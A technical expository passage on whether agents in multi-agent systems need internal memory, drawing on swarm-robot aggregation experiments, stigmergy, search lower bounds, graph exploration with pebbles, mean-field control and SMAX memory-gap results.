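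They also ran 30 trials with 40 physical e-pucks, a small research robot. After 15 minutes, all 40 robots were in one cluster in 27 trials, and 39 of the 40 were in one cluster in two other trials. In the remaining trial, the robots had split into groups of 25 and 15, which merged when the experimenters let them continue for about three more minutes. On average, the largest cluster at 15 minutes contained 98.6% of the robots.

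These results do not guarantee success from every starting arrangement. Gauci and colleagues gave proofs for one moving robot and for two, but not for larger groups. *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (2021) describes deadlocks that can stop more than three robots from gathering. *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (2025) presents an impossibility result and a different controller that always brings two robots together. With that controller, a robot turns on the spot until it sees the other, then drives straight towards it.

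Gauci and colleagues proved that no reactive controller of this kind can guarantee gathering when the robots have short-range sensors, even if they start out linked in a chain of neighbours within range. For example, if robots turn until they see another and then drive towards it, the middle robot of three may drive to one neighbour and leave the other turning on the spot forever. A robot with memory could detect that it had made a full turn without seeing another robot and start searching, though this alone would not guarantee success. In simulations with 100 robots, sensor range mattered little until it fell below about 30% of the greatest possible starting distance between two robots.

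Gauci (2014), in *Swarm Robotic Systems with Minimal Information Processing*, measured how much more slowly robots gather with the simple sensor than when they know where all the others are and drive towards the centre of the group. With 1,000 robots, the fully informed group formed a single cluster about ten times as fast. Neither group had memory, so the difference came from what the robots could sense. Memory might make up part of this difference, for example if a robot combined successive readings into a rough map of the group.

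The reactive robots also cannot stop searching once they have all gathered, so they keep using energy. Gauci and colleagues suggested that a robot could sleep after turning on the spot for some time, and wake periodically to check whether anything had changed. The robot would need internal state to keep track of time. Their performance measure covered only how quickly and tightly the robots gathered, so it did not include the energy that this use of memory could save.

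### Reactive and recurrent controllers compared

In the most direct test of memory, Gauci replaced the reactive controller with a small recurrent network that had two internal neurons and 14 adjustable parameters, instead of the reactive controller's four. Testing every combination was no longer possible, because even 21 settings per parameter would give about $3\times10^{18}$ networks. Gauci therefore used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of controllers and keeps the best.

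For a fair comparison, Gauci evolved reactive controllers with the same algorithm, using 100 runs of 1,000 generations for each type and ten robots in every simulation. Gauci then tested the best controller of each type 100 times with ten robots and 100 times with 100 robots. The table shows the final dispersion (the sum of the robots' squared distances from the centre of the group) as a percentage above the lowest possible value.

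| Number of robots | Reactive | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as in the design simulations | 77.9% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 19.4% |

Memory reduced dispersion by about 15% with ten robots, but with 100 robots the recurrent controller's dispersion was about 11% higher than the reactive controller's. Both differences were statistically significant. Given enough time, both controllers always produced a single cluster, so memory affected how quickly and tightly the robots gathered but not whether they succeeded.

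The evolutionary algorithm evaluated controllers only in swarms of ten robots, so it did not look for the best network for 100. The reversal does not mean that memory is harmful in a large swarm, because a recurrent network can copy any reactive controller.

Gauci's explanation is that the recurrent network can produce many more patterns of movement, so evolution could find one that suited a group of exactly ten robots. The reactive controller had too few patterns available to specialise in this way. Gauci suggested varying the number of robots during design.

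Another of Gauci's experiments shows that a wider field of view can also cause this problem. In teams of ten, reactive robots with a 150-degree field of view all gathered into one cluster. With the same controller and 100 robots, fewer than 20% ended up in the largest cluster. A designer should therefore test any addition to the robots' memory or sensors at the size of the final team.

An earlier study, *Evolving aggregation behaviours in multi-robot systems with binary sensors* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2013), also compared the two types of controller on physical robots. In simulation, the recurrent controller did better than the memoryless one and could gather at least 1,000 robots. In 60 physical trials with 20 e-pucks, using both controllers, an average of 86–89% of the robots were in one cluster after ten minutes. The controllers' averages therefore differed by at most about three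 percentage points, or less than one robot in 20. However, this measure would miss most of the benefit if memory mainly made the robots gather sooner.

According to the supplement to that study, *Evolving Aggregation Behaviors in Multi-Robot Systems*, the recurrent network's wheel speeds settled when the sensor reading stayed the same for several steps. They became almost a mirror image of the reactive controller's, moving the robot backwards around a circle or turning it on the spot. The memory therefore mattered mainly just after the reading changed. Gauci and colleagues concluded that memory was not essential for gathering but could make it faster.

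Memory also made the design process less reliable. One of the 100 evolutionary runs with recurrent networks produced a controller that made the robots form a ring instead of a cluster, and it did worse than the worst reactive controller.

### Collecting objects

*Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014) applies the same approach to a harder task, in which robots push scattered objects into a heap. The sensor now detects nothing, an object or another robot, so a reactive controller needs six wheel speeds. Gauci and colleagues evolved these speeds in simulations with two robots and five objects.

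The robots move to the outside of the group of objects and circle it, pushing each object slightly inwards as they touch it. They cannot tell whether they are touching an object. In ten trials with five e-pucks and 20 objects, the largest heap contained an average of 86.5% of the objects after ten minutes.

How well the controllers scaled depended on what the robots could sense. In simulations with 50 objects, Gauci and colleagues compared three types of sensor:

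- Robots that could tell other robots from objects did best at every team size. Of the sizes tested, 30 robots worked best.
- Robots that could not detect other robots did worse, but their performance followed a similar pattern.
- Robots that mistook other robots for objects did worse as the team grew. With 40 robots, they did no better than robots that stood still.

In this last case, a larger team needed more information, which a better sensor provided. Memory might also have helped if a robot could have recognised others by watching them move, but the experiment tested no controllers with memory.

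Memory could also help when the sensor is unreliable. In another simulation, a robot's sensor gave a wrong reading with some fixed probability whenever it pointed at an object or another robot. The swarm still did better than stationary robots when this probability was 40%, but at 50% to 70% it scattered the objects more widely than they had been at the start. A reactive robot acts on every false reading, while one with memory could compare several readings before acting.

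The success of these swarms is limited evidence about memory in general. Gauci was looking for behaviours suited to robots too small to hold much computing hardware, such as ones that might work inside the human body. In gathering and clustering, a robot can make progress from almost any position by repeating a simple movement, so we can learn little from them about tasks in which a robot must act on something it saw much earlier. Even a swarm that succeeds without memory might do better with it, as Gauci's ten-robot groups did.

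### Information in the robots' positions

The reactive robots retain information about the past in their positions and headings, not in their controllers. When a robot loses sight of another, its sensor reading and wheel speeds return to what they were before the sighting, but its heading has changed, so its next circle is closer to the other robot. In a Dec-POMDP, positions and headings are part of the world state, so a designer can use them without adding nodes to the controller.

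The arrangement of the group has a similar function. A heap of objects stays where the robots left it, so later pushes build on earlier ones even though no robot remembers making them.

The same idea would make memory unnecessary in a version of the cue problem where an agent scores by moving to the side shown. If the agent can turn towards that side while the cue is visible, its heading stores the cue, so it only needs to turn towards any cue it sees and go forward when the screen is blank. This is impossible in the original problem because the agents' first actions have no effect.

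Whether robots need internal memory therefore depends on how they move as well as what they sense. If collisions or slipping wheels disturb a robot's heading, the robot may lose information that an internal state would have preserved.

### Writing to the world as an action

An agent can also leave itself reminders by changing its surroundings. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, describes a reactive agent with a few external memory bits. The agent sees the bits as part of its observation, and its actions include setting and clearing them.

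The main example is the load-carrying task, here with a cart on a line of five locations. One external bit replaces a two-node controller. The cart sets the bit at the unloading end and drives right while the bit is set. It clears the bit at the loading end and then drives left.

The designer can add the bits in two ways. One is to combine every ordinary action with every possible setting of the memory, which multiplies the number of actions by $2^L$ for $L$ bits. With three bits, a cart with two moves would have 16 actions. The other is to make setting or clearing a bit a separate action. This keeps the number of actions small, but the agent loses a step whenever it writes to memory. Peshkin and colleagues used separate actions in their experiments.

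With the first method, $L$ bits that only the agent can change are equivalent to a Mealy controller with $2^L$ nodes, so moving the memory outside the agent does not make its use easier to learn.

Peshkin and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, VAPS and SARSA, on the cart problem, with 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. Each algorithm learned the shortest trip, nine steps, in most runs. They then added a second loading place, where picking up a load led to a penalty at the end of the trip. VAPS still learned a nearly optimal policy, because it attributed most of the penalty to the unusual choice that had caused it. SARSA attributed the penalty equally to all the choices along the way and did not reliably learn a good policy.

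### Marks that the whole team can see

A mark left in a shared environment can be more useful than a private memory because teammates can read it too. Biologists call coordination through such marks stigmergy. Ants, for example, follow scent trails that other ants have laid. *Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2019) builds this mechanism into a learning algorithm for teams whose members must adjust their own policies while staying coordinated.

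In the original cue problem, where both agents must be right, private memory doesn't help unless both have it. If agent 1 can leave a mark after a left cue, and both agents see the mark on the next step, both can answer correctly without internal memory. This one shared bit raises the score from 1/2 to 1, however many agents have to agree. Unlike the signal from a correlation device, the mark carries information about the world.

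Shared marks have disadvantages too. A teammate may erase or misread a mark, and an agent may have to return to its mark to use it.

Some marks appear without any deliberate action. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent made a particular other observation earlier. For example, a reader who sees a folded page corner must have seen the page unfolded before. They proved that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing information about what the agent will see next.

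In one set of experiments, a single agent searched for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid and saw only the cells around it. Learners that could see the shortest path to the goal, with 16 adjustable weights per action, outperformed learners with 64 weights that could not see it. This is not strong evidence that the path replaced memory, because the experimenters drew the path themselves, which gave the agent information about the goal that it had never collected.

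In another test, closer to ants' trails, the agent left a fading path behind it as it moved. Martin and colleagues compared agents that saw this path with larger agents that did not. The smaller agents that saw the path did at least as well, to a statistically significant level, at only one of the sizes tested, 256 weights per action.

Martin and colleagues measured memory by counting the weights that an agent learns, not the nodes of a controller. All their agents chose actions from the current observation alone, so the results show that visible paths can make a good reactive policy simpler to represent, but not how many nodes a path could replace. A direct test would vary the number of nodes with and without a visible path, in a task where reactive agents do badly without the path.

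## What theory says about memory as teams grow

Peshkin and colleagues found no clear benefit from four-node controllers in their soccer game, but they expected internal state to become important on a larger field with more players. A larger field alone would leave more out of each player's view. Extra teammates add histories that a player can't see and might need to track, but they also see places the player can't and take over some of its work.

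### A larger field and a larger team

On a larger field, more cells look alike to a player. If the field were ten times as long and ten times as wide as the original, a controller that tracked its player's exact position would need at least 3,000 nodes instead of 30, although good play may not require an exact position.

Adding players to a field of the same size makes each player's current observation more informative. If the players stand in random cells, a player away from the edge has someone next to it 26% of the time with three players on the original field, and 80% of the time with ten. But a player often cannot tell whether its neighbour is a teammate or an opponent, so it might gain from remembering an earlier sighting. If the field grows with the team, to 120 cells and 12 players, a player has a neighbour only about a third of the time.

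Extra agents can also make memory unnecessary by dividing the work. Suppose one guard must keep visiting both ends of a corridor, and the middle looks the same in both directions. The guard needs one bit to remember which end it is heading for. With two guards, each can stay at a different end, and neither needs memory.

In other tasks, a larger team needs more memory in total but no more per agent. In the cue problem where every agent must be right, ten agents need one bit each, just as two agents do. If only nine of them have that bit, the team still scores 1/2.

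Learning to use the memory does get harder as the team grows. Suppose all ten agents have one bit of memory but always say "left". If each independently starts to answer "right" on a tenth of the trials with a right cue, all ten are correct on only one in ten billion of those trials. With two agents, both are correct on one in a hundred.

### The best possible search time

Search problems let researchers study distance and team size separately. In *The ANTS Problem*, Feinerman and Korman (2017) studied $k$ identical agents that leave a common starting point to find a target on an infinite grid. Desert ants, which rarely communicate outside the nest, inspired the problem, and ANTS stands for "Ants Nearby Treasure Search".

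An adversary places the target $D$ steps from the start, and the agents do not know $D$. They move one step at a time, see only their immediate surroundings and can make random choices. They cannot communicate once the search begins.

The expected time until one of them finds the target is at least of order

$$D+\frac{D^2}{k},$$

where "of order" means up to a constant factor. The first term is the time it takes to walk to the target. The second comes from the number of places to check. There are about $2D^2$ grid points within distance $D$, and $k$ agents can visit at most $k$ new ones per step.

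To prove the second part, suppose the expected time $T$ were less than $D^2/4k$. By time $2T$ the agents would have visited fewer than $D^2/2$ points, so most of the points within distance $D$ would remain unvisited. At least one point within that distance would then have less than an even chance of being visited by time $2T$. If the adversary put the target there, the expected time would be more than $T$, a contradiction. The argument holds even if the agents have unlimited memory and know $k$.

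The table gives the value of the formula for a target 1,000 steps away, leaving out the constant factor.

| Agents | $D+D^2/k$ | Speed-up over one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 101,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 501 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 910 |

Once there are about as many agents as steps to the target, most of the time goes on walking, and further agents bring little.

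### Information about the size of the team

Feinerman and Korman also gave an algorithm that achieves this time up to a constant factor. Each agent repeats three operations:

1. Walk to a random point within some radius of the start.
2. Search in a spiral around that point, for a time proportional to the square of the radius divided by $k$.
3. Return to the start.

Each agent works through a series of doubling radii, then starts again from the smallest and goes one radius further. Once the radius is at least $D$, each agent has a chance of order $1/k$ of landing close enough to find the target, so the $k$ agents together have a roughly constant chance of finding it on each such trip.

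The agents need to know $k$ to set the length of the spiral, but a rough estimate is enough. The designer can round $k$ to a power of two and give each agent only the exponent, which takes about $\log_2 \log_2 k$ bits. For 1,000 agents the exponent is 10, which takes four bits, and for a million it is 20, which takes five.

Feinerman and Korman proved that any algorithm that stays within a constant factor of the ideal time needs at least this much information, up to an additive constant. Agents without any such information must be slower than the ideal by a factor that grows slightly faster than $\log k$.

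An agent that does not know the size of its team has to prepare for many possible sizes. The proof divides the area around the start into rings, and the number of rings grows with the logarithm of the largest team considered. For each ring, there is a team size at which every member must do a full share of work there. An agent that could be in any of these teams must therefore do its share in every ring.

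A larger team therefore needs more memory here, but a thousandfold increase in team size adds only about one bit. Unlike the memory in most other tasks, this bit stores a fact about the team rather than a record of what the agent has seen. Feinerman and Korman required the same program for every team size, but a designer who knows the size can build it into the controller's rules, so no node has to store it.

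### Memory for travelling further

The bound on information leaves out the memory agents use to navigate. *Trade-offs between Selection Complexity and Performance when Searching the Plane without Communication* (Lenzen, Lynch and colleagues, 2014) includes this memory by modelling each of $n$ agents as a finite-state controller. The agents don't know where they are and observe nothing on the way, but they can return to the start at any time.

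If the designer knows $D$, five nodes are enough, one for each of the four directions and one for returning. An agent chooses up or down at random and walks that way, stopping with probability $1/D$ before each step. It then does the same with left or right, and returns to the start.

On one trip, an agent chooses the two correct directions with probability 1/4. It stops at exactly the right height with probability at least $1/(4D)$, and then walks far enough sideways with probability at least 1/4. Each trip therefore finds the target with probability at least $1/(64D)$. A trip takes at most about $2D$ steps on average, so a single agent needs on the order of $D^2$ steps, and $n$ agents need on the order of $D^2/n+D$, which matches the ideal time.

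However, the agents must produce a very small probability accurately, which may be hard for a simple device or an insect. An agent with only a fair coin can stop with probability 1/1,024 by tossing it ten times and stopping only if every toss lands tails. Counting the tosses takes four more bits, which brings the total to seven bits for a distance of 1,024. A distance of about a million takes eight bits in total. Storing a single exact coordinate would take at least 10 bits for the shorter distance and 20 for the longer one.

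Lenzen and colleagues therefore measured an agent's resources as

$$\chi=b+\log \ell,$$

where $b$ is the number of memory bits and $1/2^\ell$ is a lower limit on the probabilities that the agent uses. The algorithm for known $D$ needs $\chi$ to be about $\log\log D$ plus a constant. When the agents do not know $D$, they can start with a small estimate and keep increasing it, which raises the requirement to about $3\log\log D$.

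They also proved that agents with much less than this search badly. Suppose $\chi$ is below $\log\log D$ by a margin that grows with $D$, and the number of agents is at most some fixed power of $D$. Then there is a target position that the agents almost certainly need at least $D^{2-o(1)}$ steps to find, nearly as long as one good searcher would take. For 1,024 agents and a distance of 1,024, the ideal time is about 2,000 steps and $D^2$ is about a million. The theorem concerns very large $D$, so these numbers only indicate the scale.

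The agents fail because they forget too quickly. After relatively few steps, an agent's earlier node hardly affects which node it is likely to be in. An agent either keeps returning to the start and never gets far, or stays close to a straight line whose direction depends on which group of nodes it has ended up in. There are at most as many groups as nodes, so the agents share a few lines. Extra agents mostly follow the same lines and leave the rest of the plane unexplored.

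This result supports the part of the 2000 expectation about the field. The resources each agent needs grow with distance, but extremely slowly, and a reasonable number of extra agents cannot make up for a lack of them. The theorem does not imply that a larger field needs more nodes, because the standard definition of a controller allows any probabilities, and five nodes are then enough at every distance. Soccer players also see walls and other players, which can help them find their way without memory.

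### Agents that serve as memory

Extra agents can replace memory if they can communicate. According to Feinerman and Korman, Emek and colleagues showed that finite-state agents able to exchange information throughout the search can achieve the ideal search time without knowing the team's size.

Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018), in *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents*, worked out how many agents can replace a given amount of memory in another task, visiting every junction of an unknown network with $n$ junctions. The junctions have no names, but the exits at each one are numbered. The agents start together, move in step and make no random choices. Agents at the same junction can see each other's controller nodes.

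A single agent needs on the order of $\log n$ bits of memory to explore every such network. Disser and colleagues proved that on the order of $\log\log n$ agents can do the same with a constant number of bits each.

Most of these agents serve as movable markers. If a marker can stand at any of 1,024 places along a route, its position stores ten bits. The agent that does the exploring can use this as follows:

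1. With a small memory, it follows a route through a number of junctions that is exponential in the number of bits.
2. It places a few markers along the route. Their positions store more bits than it had before.
3. With this larger memory it follows a longer route, places more markers and continues.

If each round doubled the memory, starting from one bit, five rounds would give 32 bits, enough to number about four billion junctions. A sixth would give 64 bits, enough for the square of that number. This is why the number of agents grows only as $\log\log n$.

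The team has far less total internal memory than a single agent would need, because the agents store most of the information in their positions. Reactive swarm robots also do this, but these agents move deliberately to store and read the information.

Disser and colleagues also proved that fewer agents are not enough, even if each has somewhat more memory. For any $k$ agents with $s$ nodes each, they constructed a network with of order

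$$s^{2^{5k}}$$

junctions that the agents cannot fully explore. Doubling each agent's bits of memory replaces $s$ with $s^2$, which doubles the exponent. Adding an agent multiplies the exponent by 32. In this bound, a new agent therefore counts for as much as doubling everyone's memory five times.

Disser and colleagues cite proofs that no single agent with finite memory can explore every two-dimensional maze, but that two cooperating agents with finite memory can.

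These results depend on the agents recognising one another and reading each other's nodes. Peshkin and colleagues' soccer players could do neither, so extra teammates could not have served as markers. The results also depend on the agents not using randomness. A random walk of about $n^5\log n$ steps visits every junction with high probability, and the walker needs memory only to know when to stop.

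### When a large group becomes predictable

A member of a small team may have to work out what each teammate is doing. In a very large group of interchangeable agents, it may be enough to know what share of the group is in each situation, and this share can be predicted with near certainty.

Suppose each agent is in situation A with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The table shows how far the share of agents in situation A typically is from 30%, measured by the standard deviation.

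| Agents | Typical deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32 |
| 11 | 14 |
| 100 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 |

Cui, Hauck and colleagues (2023) built a theory of partially informed teams on this effect in *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior*. The mean field, $\mu_t$, is the distribution of agents over their individual states. An agent's next state depends on its current state, its action and the mean field. Its observation $o$ depends on its current state and the mean field. All agents follow the same policy $\pi_t$, which chooses an action from the current observation and the time.

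With infinitely many agents and finitely many states, the mean field changes according to

$$\mu_{t+1}(x')=\sum_{x,o,a}\mu_t(x)\,P(o\mid x,\mu_t)\,\pi_t(a\mid o)\,P(x'\mid x,a,\mu_t).$$

This equation is deterministic, so a designer who knows the starting distribution can calculate $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and so on before the agents begin, and build them into the policy. An agent then needs only a clock to know the group's current distribution. The same was true of small teams whose members move and observe independently from a known start, but in the mean-field model the agents can influence one another, though only through the group's overall distribution.

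Cui and colleagues proved that the distribution of agents in a finite group approaches the calculated mean field as the number of agents $N$ grows. With finitely many states and actions, the error is of order $1/\sqrt N$. They also proved that the best policy for an infinite group is nearly the best for a large finite one. These proofs assume that small changes in the mean field have only small effects on movement, observations and reward.

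"Best" here means best among policies that use no memory except the clock. The theorem therefore removes one reason for memory, keeping track of the group, but an agent may still need to remember facts about its own situation. Suppose every agent sees a private cue, and the team's score is the share of agents that later name their own cue correctly. One bit of memory per agent raises the expected score from 1/2 to 1 for any team size. Cui and colleagues note that their model can include such memory as part of each agent's state.

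They tested their method on tasks such as gathering in one place and aligning headings like a flock of birds. With 200 agents, it usually did about as well as IPPO and MAPPO, the learning algorithms in the benchmark audit. As the number of agents increased, the trained policies quickly approached their large-group performance.

In one version of the flocking task, the agents still aligned when they used the first time step's policy at every step, so they did not even need a clock. However, a learning algorithm that received no information about the mean field during training failed to find a useful policy of this kind, which suggests that information agents do not need when they act can still make learning easier.

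### When a large group stays unpredictable

Cui and colleagues give an example where adding agents does not make it easier to predict which rules the world will follow. Suppose each agent starts in state A or B with equal probability, and the rules depend on which state has the majority. With an odd number of agents, A has the majority half of the time, whether there are 11 agents or a million and one. An agent that saw an early sign of which rules applied could gain from remembering it.

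Shared random events cause a similar problem. A storm that hits every agent at once does not average out over a large group the way independent engine failures do. The theory of Cui and colleagues does not cover shared events. Agents that can see the storm's effects only briefly may need to remember them.

The argument also fails if an agent depends on a few particular neighbours. If an agent must react to the three agents next to it, and each is in situation A with probability 0.3, the share in A among those three typically deviates from 30% by 26 percentage points, even if the whole group has a million members. Cui and colleagues list sparse interactions and physical collisions as extensions for future work.

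Soccer fits these assumptions poorly. One player has the ball, players block each other, and it matters which player is near the goal. Even a full side of eleven is small enough for chance to make a large difference, as the table shows.

### What a larger team costs a planner

Like the nonlinear program, any exact evaluation of controllers needs one value for each combination of world state and nodes. The total is

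$$|S|\prod_i |Q_i|,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of world states and $|Q_i|$ is the number of nodes of agent $i$. If every agent has one node, the product is 1 and adding agents does not increase it. If every agent has four nodes, each new agent multiplies it by four.

The table assumes 100 world states. In the last column, all agents run the same controller and are interchangeable, so only the number of agents in each node matters.

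| Agents | Four nodes each | Eight nodes each | Four nodes each, interchangeable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 102,400 | 3,276,800 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 104,857,600 | 107,374,182,400 | 28,600 |

Doubling the number of nodes in each agent's controller quadruples the number of values for two agents but multiplies it by 1,024 for ten. Solving the equations by standard elimination takes time proportional to the cube of their number, so going from 1,600 equations to 105 million multiplies the time by about $3\times10^{14}$.

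The problem is much smaller when agents are interchangeable, which is part of the appeal of mean-field methods. This reduction is not available when the world state records where each individual is, and the number of world states then usually grows with the team as well. Adding a fourth player to the soccer game raises the number of world states from 73,080 to about 2.6 million, before counting any controller nodes.

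Learning algorithms such as Peshkin and colleagues' avoid these equations, and each agent's calculations do not grow with the team. But the shared reward becomes harder to interpret. Suppose the reward is the sum of independent contributions, one from each agent, with equal variance. The variance of the reward then grows in proportion to the number of agents, so a team of ten needs about five times as many trials as a team of two to detect the same improvement from one agent's memory. Agents in a larger team may therefore learn to use memory less, even if memory has become more valuable.

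### Memory gaps and team size

The 2026 benchmark audit by Tessera and colleagues makes it possible to compare the memory gap with the number of agents. It lists the median gap for each map in SMAX, an imitation of StarCraft battles. The names of the fixed maps give the number of units on each side. For example, in 5m_vs_6m a team of five faces six enemies.

| Map | Team | Enemies | Memory gap |
|---|---|---|---|
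| 3m | 3 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 2s3z | 5 | 5 | 1.24 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 6 | 0.36 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 8 | 0.17 |
| 8m | 8 | 8 | 1.13 |
| 3s5z | 8 | 8 | 1.17 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 9 | 0.34 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 11 | 0.95 |

The memory gap is small for the two smallest teams and large for the largest, but it does not increase steadily with team size. The rank correlation between team size and memory gap is about 0.40, where 1 would mean that larger teams always had larger gaps. With only nine maps, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time.

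Whether the enemy has more units seems to matter at least as much as team size. The average gap is 0.94 on the four maps with equal sides and 0.41 on the five where the team is outnumbered. For the three teams of eight, the gaps are 1.13 and 1.17 against eight enemies but 0.34 against nine. Outnumbered teams may lose too often for memory to make much difference. Unit types also vary between maps, so even a clear trend would not isolate the effect of team size.

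The three maps with random units and starting positions are a better comparison, because they belong to one series. Here the gap falls as the team grows:

| Units in the team | Memory gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.21 |

This is the opposite of what the 2000 expectation suggests, but three maps are very little evidence. If the gaps were in random order, they would fall steadily one time in six.

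The decline could mean that agents in larger teams need memory less, or that they learn to use it less well. Tessera and colleagues gave every agent its own network and trained teams of all sizes for 10 million steps. A team of 20 therefore had four times as many networks to train as a team of five, and its reward depended on more agents' choices. Training the largest teams for longer could show whether the gap stays small.
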